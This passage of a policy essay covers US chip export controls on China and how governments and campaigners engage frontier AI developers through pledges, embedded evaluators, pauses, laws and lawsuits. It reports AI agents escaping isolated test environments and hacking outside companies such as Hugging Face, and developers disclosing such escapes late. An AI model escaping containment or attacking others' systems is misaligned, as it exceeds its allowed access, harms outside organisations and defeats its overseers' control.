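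The rule of November 2026 is meant to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China or about 20 other countries. That is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Commerce Department calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 16,000 and an H20 about 2,400.

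The limit would still allow a modest amount of frontier work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which calculates as fast as an H100. The run would take about five months on 750 such chips. But Meta used about 16,000 H100s, some 22 times the limit, to train its largest model of 2024.

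The rule adds up the capacity of sites that operate as a single pool, so companies can't avoid it by dividing one cluster between buildings (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Renting from separate, unconnected centres might still work for running finished models, which needs less communication between chips than training large ones. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for a restricted customer (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

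Enforcement will depend heavily on data centres knowing their customers. If a centre cannot or will not say who owns its customers, the government will presume that the exporter knew the chips were for a restricted use. Officials will review licence applications case by case (The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026), so they could still use access to chips as a bargaining tool.

China called the rule economic coercion that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But the Shenzhen summit went ahead two days later. China also had other leverage, since its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium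 and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of the month (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). So far, containment has not stopped the dialogue, perhaps because China hopes good relations with Trump will prevent further controls.

### What the controls have done

Export controls have probably kept China's computing capacity well below what it would otherwise have been. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in its database of large AI systems, and China about 15%. The database covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners had reason not to disclose their systems. It also counted chips by location, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad.

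Smuggling narrows the gap by an uncertain amount. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted chips through the cloud. Both examples appear in a section of Dodge and Hochberg (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote.

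China still made few AI chips almost three years after the controls took effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department and had an interest in showing that they worked, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei had relied on evasion even for its own chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain more than two million pieces of silicon for its chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each chip uses two pieces, so that would be enough for a million chips before defects.

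The gap between the countries' models looks much smaller than the gap in computing power. At the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Trump has put the American lead at a year to a year and a half. Mythos, a system from the American developer Anthropic, can find and exploit serious software flaws. Anthropic expected open or foreign models to match it within six to 18 months, according to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*.

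Nobody knows how long this lag would have been without the controls, so it doesn't measure what they achieved. Chinese developers can learn from the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, which requires access to the models rather than to American chips. A short lag may therefore be better evidence of how quickly China can copy a discovery than of whether it could have made the discovery itself. The lag on public tests may also understate the practical gap, since a company needs many chips to run a model for millions of users.

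In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2024), Han, Jiang and Mei used patent data and found that decoupling in a technology was associated with more Chinese patents but lower productivity and market value for Chinese firms. Most of the data predates the chip controls, and a company can file many patents without inventing anything useful. A 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers affected by export controls also lost about $130 billion in market value, along with profits and jobs.

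### Do sales or controls help China more?

Opponents of export controls say the controls force China to build its own chip industry. Supporters say chip sales speed up China's most advanced AI work. Both effects can occur, but on different timescales.

Suppose China makes the equivalent of 200,000 H200s in the first year. If the United States sells it another 500,000 every year, Chinese output grows by 30% a year. If the United States sells none, Chinese customers have to buy domestic chips, and output grows by 60% a year. The figures below are in thousands.

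| Year | Supply with sales | Supply without sales | Total so far with sales | Total so far without sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 200 | 700 | 200 |
| 3 | 838 | 512 | 2,298 | 1,032 |
| 5 | 1,071 | 1,311 | 4,309 | 3,162 |
| 7 | 1,465 | 3,355 | 7,017 | 8,615 |

In this invented example, sales give China more chips in each of the first four years and more in total over the first six. A government that expects the decisive AI advances within a few years should therefore refuse to sell, while one that expects a contest lasting decades might prefer to sell. But if controls on chipmaking tools hold the growth of China's chip production to 30% either way, refusing to sell permanently leaves China with 500,000 fewer chips a year. The case for denying chips therefore depends largely on how well the United States and its allies can keep the tools from China.

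The case for selling also requires China to keep buying. China had been subsidising its chip industry since 2014, well before the controls. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chips, and in November 2026 Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for H200s. Chinese leaders evidently want self-sufficiency whether or not Washington sells, so sales are unlikely to create the lasting dependence that Lutnick hoped for.

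Demand for H200s may also be weak because Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. If their orders rise now that the United States has restricted renting, that would suggest that renting had been replacing purchases. The companies may also be waiting for Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested China could buy them in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

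### The Gulf states

The United States has made chip sales more conditional for the Gulf monarchies, which also trade with China. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, after G42 agreed under American pressure to remove Huawei equipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company. The benefits came in stages, and inspectors could check whether the condition had been met.

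According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule added a general licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. This lets Washington stop later deliveries, but it can't easily take back chips already sent.

But the Gulf states are also buying influence. MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. It is also a partner in Stargate, the planned $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI announced with Trump in January 2025. If American developers come to rely on Gulf money, they will have the same reason as exporters to lobby against a cutoff.

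### Détente or denial

The historian Niall Ferguson and his critics agree that China is behind in AI and would benefit from limits, but they draw opposite conclusions. Ferguson argues for a new détente based on AI arms control. He compares the present to 1945–1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, and fears that China might act before the American lead becomes decisive, for example by asserting control over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's best chips. He wants the two countries to stop others from acquiring models as capable as Mythos.

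Ferguson accepts that the Soviet Union waited to negotiate until it had nearly caught up, but thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is weaker. The precedents count against this view, possibly because weaker states fear that an agreement will make their weakness permanent. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and Stalin's government refused and built its own bomb. China has likewise declined to discuss limits on its nuclear arsenal while that arsenal remains much smaller than America's.

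Ferguson's fear of pre-emption also assumes that China sees AI as a decisive weapon. He does not show that Xi believes this, though American officials have encouraged the idea. Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is "super intelligence", his preferred term). Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, has called for the United States to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". If Chinese leaders think such a lead will be permanent, each new export control will look more threatening, as in Jervis's spiral model.

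Dodge and Hochberg expect China to use arms control to slow the United States while cheating on its own commitments. They want Washington to deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent, and to develop AI as fast as possible. They cite Atoms for Peace, which sometimes helped states move towards the nuclear weapons it was meant to discourage, and they doubt that inspectors could ever tell what a general-purpose model is doing.

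Their objection is strongest for rules about how AI is used, because the same model can write a legal brief or plan a cyberattack. It is weaker for rules about large training runs. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the snapshots match its declared training run. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory to find undeclared ones. No government has tried this on a rival, and a developer might hide chips or tamper with them.

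Dodge and Hochberg prefer to deny chips to China, which requires much of the same information as an arms agreement. If Washington cannot tell who is using chips in a Malaysian data centre, it cannot keep China from using them. An arms agreement would be harder to verify, since the chips would be inside China and the Chinese government could obstruct inspectors. But better chip tracking would make both policies more practical.

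A more limited position is to talk and share selected research without restricting AI development. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and have compared what each country means by basic terms. This comparison matters because officials who agree on "human control" without defining it have agreed on very little.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether sharing research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It finds that verification methods and shared safety protocols are the most suitable areas for cooperation. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety technology, *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), suggests that the complexity of a safeguard also limits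 cooperation. Governments can explain a simple safeguard in general terms, but a complex one requires scientists to work together closely, which exposes more secrets.

A government could also demonstrate restraint on its own. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner discuss signals that carry a penalty or an expense, including public commitments that would be embarrassing to break and safeguards that a government has to keep paying for. For example, the United States could let Chinese observers watch a test in which a military system stops when its operator withdraws permission. China would learn that the safeguard exists, but not that every American system has it.

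### Chips, safety research and warnings

The five questions from the formal models give different answers for each thing that the two governments might exchange.

| Question | Chips | Safety research | Incident warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it matter whether the rival is fearful or ambitious? | A great deal | Less, because both kinds want control of their own systems | Little, because both kinds want to avoid accidents |
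| Can the engager withdraw the benefit? | Future sales, but not installed chips | No, once the rival has learned it | Yes, by ceasing to send warnings |
| Does it feed the dangerous capability? | Yes, directly | Sometimes | Rarely, unless a warning reveals a usable flaw |
| Can the engager observe the behaviour it wants? | Only with inspections or remote monitoring | Partly, through published tests | Poorly, because silence may mean safety or concealment |
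| Could payment prolong the problem? | Yes, if threats earn access | Little, if no money changes hands | Little, unless alarms earn concessions |

Chips are the worst benefit to offer without conditions, but access to them can be rented instead of sold. A data centre can cut off a customer who rents computing power, whereas a buyer keeps a chip for years. If Washington wanted to give China computing power in return for restraint, supervised renting would give it more leverage than the H200 sales it currently allows. The supervision would have to be good, because a customer who copied a finished model before losing access would keep most of the benefit.

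Safety research can unintentionally make AI more capable. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. Tests for dangerous abilities carry another risk, since someone may learn how to make a biological weapon from a detailed test of whether a model can help make one. The US and Chinese governments could share how they organise such tests, and what they do when a model fails, without sharing the questions.

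Warnings are the easiest kind of exchange between rival governments to justify, and there is a close precedent from the cold war. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. Neither had to trust the other's wider aims, because both wanted to prevent a mistaken response to an accident.

An AI channel would be harder to rely on. In 1986 the Soviet government said nothing about the Chernobyl disaster until Swedish instruments picked up the radiation. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might leave no comparable trace abroad, so a government embarrassed by an accident could keep quiet for longer. It might also be unclear whether an incident was an accident. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations,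 as Dodge and Hochberg recount. A channel for accidents would be little use against an attack that one of the governments had ordered.

Having a communication channel does not ensure that anyone will answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The governments would learn more from regular drills, with named officials and an agreed reply time, than from another promise to communicate.

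### Where the cold-war comparison breaks down

The basic predicament resembles that of détente. Each government wants to avoid a disaster and expects the other to exploit its restraint. Each also has domestic factions and companies that make a stable policy difficult. Allies also matter, because the strongest controls on chipmaking tools depend on Dutch and Japanese companies, much as the American embargo on pipeline equipment depended on European ones.

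AI changes much faster than missiles did. The first strategic arms talks took 30 months to produce an agreement, and the missiles they covered stayed in service for many years. If Anthropic's estimate for Mythos is right, rivals could match a model long before negotiators finished a treaty about it. An agreement would have to cover testing, chips or procedures that outlast any one system.

Satellites cannot count copies of an AI model the way they could count missile silos. Large data centres are easier to detect because of their size and heavy electricity use, but a satellite cannot tell whether one is training a dangerous model or recommending videos.

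Private ownership complicates any bargain over AI. The Soviet government owned its missile factories, and the American government bought everything its missile makers produced. American AI companies sell to the public and compete with one another, so a president who promised restraint to Xi would need their consent or a law. China's AI companies are private too, but its government can direct them more easily and has more control over what foreigners learn. If both governments made the same promise, it could therefore be easier to check whether the United States was keeping it.

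The greatest difference is in what a government can offer. Kissinger could offer grain and export credit, which helped the Soviet economy but added little directly to its missiles. In AI, what China has most reason to want is often the capability that worries the United States. Nixon faced the same problem with powerful computers in 1974 and refused to sell them while continuing détente. An American government that wanted a similar arrangement with China could withhold chips and offer something less dangerous, such as lower tariffs. The United States agreed in 2026 to negotiate tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but it has not tied those cuts to anything China does with AI.

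## AI developers: voluntary commitments, funding and outside access

The American government has far more power over its own AI companies than over China. It can investigate them, sue them or restrict them by law, but so far it has mostly asked them for promises. Many people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe have also engaged with the companies, by funding or joining them.

### What developers want

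Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable AI models. To governments and safety campaigners, they are partly adversarial actors. Their managers want to avoid a disaster, which would hurt them too. But the companies also gain from staying ahead of their rivals and keeping their methods secret, and most of the harm from an accident could fall on outsiders.

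Both motives were visible in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was examining Anthropic's internal data at the time and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times. Amodei may well have been sincere, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but his call is weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up by itself.

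Secrecy is just as hard to interpret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could also speed up other developers. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

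The tools of engagement have close counterparts in dealings with AI developers. Recognition means a role in making policy, such as an invitation to the White House to agree on safety standards. Finance covers investment, grants and government contracts. Technical cooperation covers joint safety research and outside testing. The alternatives to engagement are binding law, liability in court, boycotts and refusal to work for the companies.

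### The pledges of 2023

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if it had published evidence of compliance by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%.

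These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company with excellent but unpublished security would have scored zero for security, even though the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. The scoring also gave full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound to companies that made no models for producing them, which is partly why the average for labelling was 92%.

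The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals them can run the model without its developer's permission. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the other five earned at most two of the three available points each, so the average can be at most 20.8%. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible.

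Companies complied most readily when doing so also helped them sell their products. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public safety information with the government. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the pledges changed anything, because some companies would have taken the same steps anyway.

OpenAI's high score did not mean its systems were under control, either. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 questions, but few of them concerned what its own models might do inside the company. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company.

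### Pausing before or after an accident

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous abilities, but it dropped this unilateral pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Keeping the pledge when pausing meant losing business would have been a costly signal of Anthropic's intentions. The promise alone was much weaker evidence, because a company can usually rewrite its own policy.

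Developers paused some work after the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

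These pauses show that companies can hold back despite competition. No law required the pauses, and they were presumably expensive. But the companies chose when to pause and for how long, and they acted after their systems had caused trouble. Anthropic's old pledge was meant to prevent the first accident, and prevention matters more if that accident could be too severe to recover from.

Outsiders also relied heavily on the companies to reveal what had happened. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that developers often disclosed such escapes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

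### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic has largely carried out its promise with METR. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun work. On 16 November, OpenAI set out agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the groups published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with METR's access as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

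| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests of their behaviour |
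| Publication | Anthropic can redact details but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches it.

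OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen these relationships and that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a broader assessment in early 2027. But as the AI blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the narrow scope leaves a large gap because none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

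OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. He accused the company of trying to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise. The assessors' published terms support his account of the access, although he may bear a grudge over his dismissal. The dismissals may also make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell outsiders.

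The companies choose their evaluators, which gives the evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work while the two run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. METR takes no payment for risk assessments and doesn't need the developers' money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months by August 2026. It still needs the developers' permission to do the assessments.

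This dependence has not prevented public criticism. In May METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later. This one case counts against the view that access always stops evaluators from criticising a company, but it doesn't show that every evaluator would be as frank or every company as tolerant.

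An evaluator with complete access to a model may see everything it has done and still not know what it would do in a new situation. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model's behaviour outside the test, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Weapons inspectors in North Korea, by contrast, could check whether a reactor was running.

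### The White House order and accord

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). OpenAI already had voluntary agreements with American and British government institutes, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. A voluntary system can find problems in the models companies submit, but it gives officials no power to block a release.

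On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee everything. But the document doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

At a later meeting, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first committee review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines improve on the 2023 pledges, which had no mechanism for checking progress. They make it possible to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor saw anything important.

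The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access, because meeting a weak official standard can give a company a respectable way to abandon a stronger promise of its own. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. That is probably true, because the accord calls for independent assessment but doesn't require employee-like access.

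### Laws and lawsuits

The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has restricted particular uses of AI. Since August 2025, for example, it has banned offering therapy by AI alone.

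For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while a $1 million American fine would equal about ten minutes of revenue. The American laws may still matter because they make a company's published promises enforceable, but they let the company write much of its own standard. A developer in California can weaken its framework as long as it publishes and explains the change.

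State officials can also sue under older laws. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company surrender profits from its allegedly risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. Whatever the court decides, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that an embedded evaluator could only request.

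Officials also had leverage when OpenAI needed permission to restructure itself as a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The concession that the group considers most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions about safety and security. Granting permission in return for concessions was a form of conditional engagement. The officials gave up their leverage when they granted permission, but they can ask a court to enforce the agreement.

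California, however, has a financial reason to go easy on AI developers. AI-related companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This helped turn the state's projected budget deficit into a surplus, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state sued OpenAI anyway, but slowing the industry down would be hard for a state that relies on the industry's money to balance its budget.

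### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have a much longer record of regulating themselves. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry later set up Responsible Care, a code of conduct for members of its trade association. At first the scheme relied on members to report their own compliance and had no explicit penalties for those who fell short.

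King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and allowed for the possibility that companies with particular problems had been more likely to join. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Joining may have improved members' reputations enough to relieve them of outside pressure.

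In a companion study of industrial accidents, however, the same two economists found that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and kills its own workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, their voluntary efforts should work better against failures that would damage their own business than against risks that fall mainly on other people.

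American nuclear operators built a stronger system in 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspectors visited and graded every plant, and chief executives learned how their companies compared. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that this worked because another serious accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power across the country. Safety records improved greatly in the 1980s, but government rules also became stricter, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the institute.

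The institute still needed a regulator's backing. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers had not made the necessary changes. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown.

As with nuclear operators, a disaster at one AI company could bring harsh regulation on all of them. But most electricity companies in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted METR's evidence because it might help competitors. AI companies may therefore find it much harder to copy the part of the nuclear system that made managers feel ashamed in front of their peers.

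### The dispute over working with developers

People worried about AI have disagreed for years about whether to help the companies that build it. A 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten compares their position to that of environmentalists who go to the same parties as oil executives. The essay largely defends cooperation, on the grounds that companies give safety researchers money and access to the latest models, and may listen when the researchers propose common rules. It also argues that a campaign to shame developers would hurt the companies most responsive to it and let those that care less take the lead.

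This argument depends on how much time a withdrawal would gain. Suppose a careful developer would build superintelligent AI in 2040 with a 10% risk of catastrophe. A careless rival would run a 20% risk in the same year, but each further year of safety research cuts its risk by a tenth. If the careful developer withdraws and the rival finishes in 2044, the risk is about 13%, which is higher than if the careful developer had stayed. Withdrawal lowers the risk only if it delays superintelligent AI by more than about six and a half years.

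Opponents answer that working with developers speeds up the whole race. Safety researchers bring skill and respectability to a company, and some of their work improves its products. The essay concedes that people worried about AI safety helped to start several leading developers, and that founding OpenAI probably started a race with DeepMind, an older AI company that Google owns. If each careful new entrant makes the others hurry, comparing one careful developer with one careless rival leaves out most of the harm.

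The clearest historical case is a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk. In 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. The two organisations also had close personal ties, which the foundation disclosed. Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers who advised the foundation, one of them Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

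The board seat gave the foundation a voice at OpenAI but did not keep OpenAI a nonprofit research group. In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Several of its safety researchers left to found Anthropic, which became another competitor, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which by then included the former Open Philanthropy employee Helen Toner, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many with valuable shares at stake, threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but keeping him out risked losing most of the company's staff.

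The grant probably did not create the race either. OpenAI had other wealthy backers, and by its own account it raised roughly $135 million in donations as a nonprofit, so the foundation supplied a little over a fifth. Critics can argue that the grant lent OpenAI credibility with people who might otherwise have opposed it or refused to work there, but nobody has measured that effect.

Refusing to work for a company can change its conduct, but a rival may take over the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies, including Palantir, continued the project, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

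Withholding money may also make a company's behaviour worse. Hartzmark and Shue (2023) found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that heavy polluters emitted more per unit of output when their cost of capital rose, while companies that were already clean barely improved when theirs fell. A polluter short of cash tends to keep running its old equipment, because cleaner equipment takes years to pay for itself.

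An AI developer short of cash might similarly cut safety research before product development. But frontier training requires enormous spending up front, so expensive capital would also limit the most dangerous part of the business. An old factory can keep polluting without new investment, but a developer needs new investment to build a much larger model. Hartzmark and Shue's finding is therefore a reason to worry about what a company would cut first, but it doesn't imply that a boycott would make AI more dangerous.

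A boycott by worried investors would make little difference now. Half of California's venture funding in 2026 comes to about $183 billion, some 6,000 times the $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted in 2017. That grant came with a board seat, but a foundation could hardly expect one for the same sum today, which weakens the case for buying influence.

### How companies differ from cold-war states

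A government can require an AI developer to admit inspectors, fine it for lying, and protect employees who report dangers, whereas no court could order Brezhnev to hand over his files. Investors can also help governments put pressure on developers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and a listed company that hides a serious risk from its shareholders can be sued by them.

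A developer may also keep a voluntary commitment because it expects the government to pass a harsher law if it doesn't, just as the threat of a shutdown made nuclear operators more likely to follow the nuclear institute's advice. Officials therefore weaken voluntary agreements when they rule out regulation in advance. They may be tempted to do so because they want the industry's taxes and investment, or because they fear falling behind China.

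Entrenchment also means something different when another company can take a developer's place. In the worked example at the start, the danger from a regime lasted as long as the regime did. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, its engineers would find jobs elsewhere and its rivals would take its customers, so the danger might hardly fall. But engagement can prolong a way of developing AI that leaves the main safety decisions to companies racing each other.

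A campaigner deciding whether to help one developer therefore has to consider what the others will do. A legislature can avoid part of this problem by applying the same rule to every developer in its market, so that a careful company does not lose business by obeying it. The legislature also does not need to know whether a chief executive is sincere. But a national law cannot bind a developer that trains and sells its models entirely abroad.
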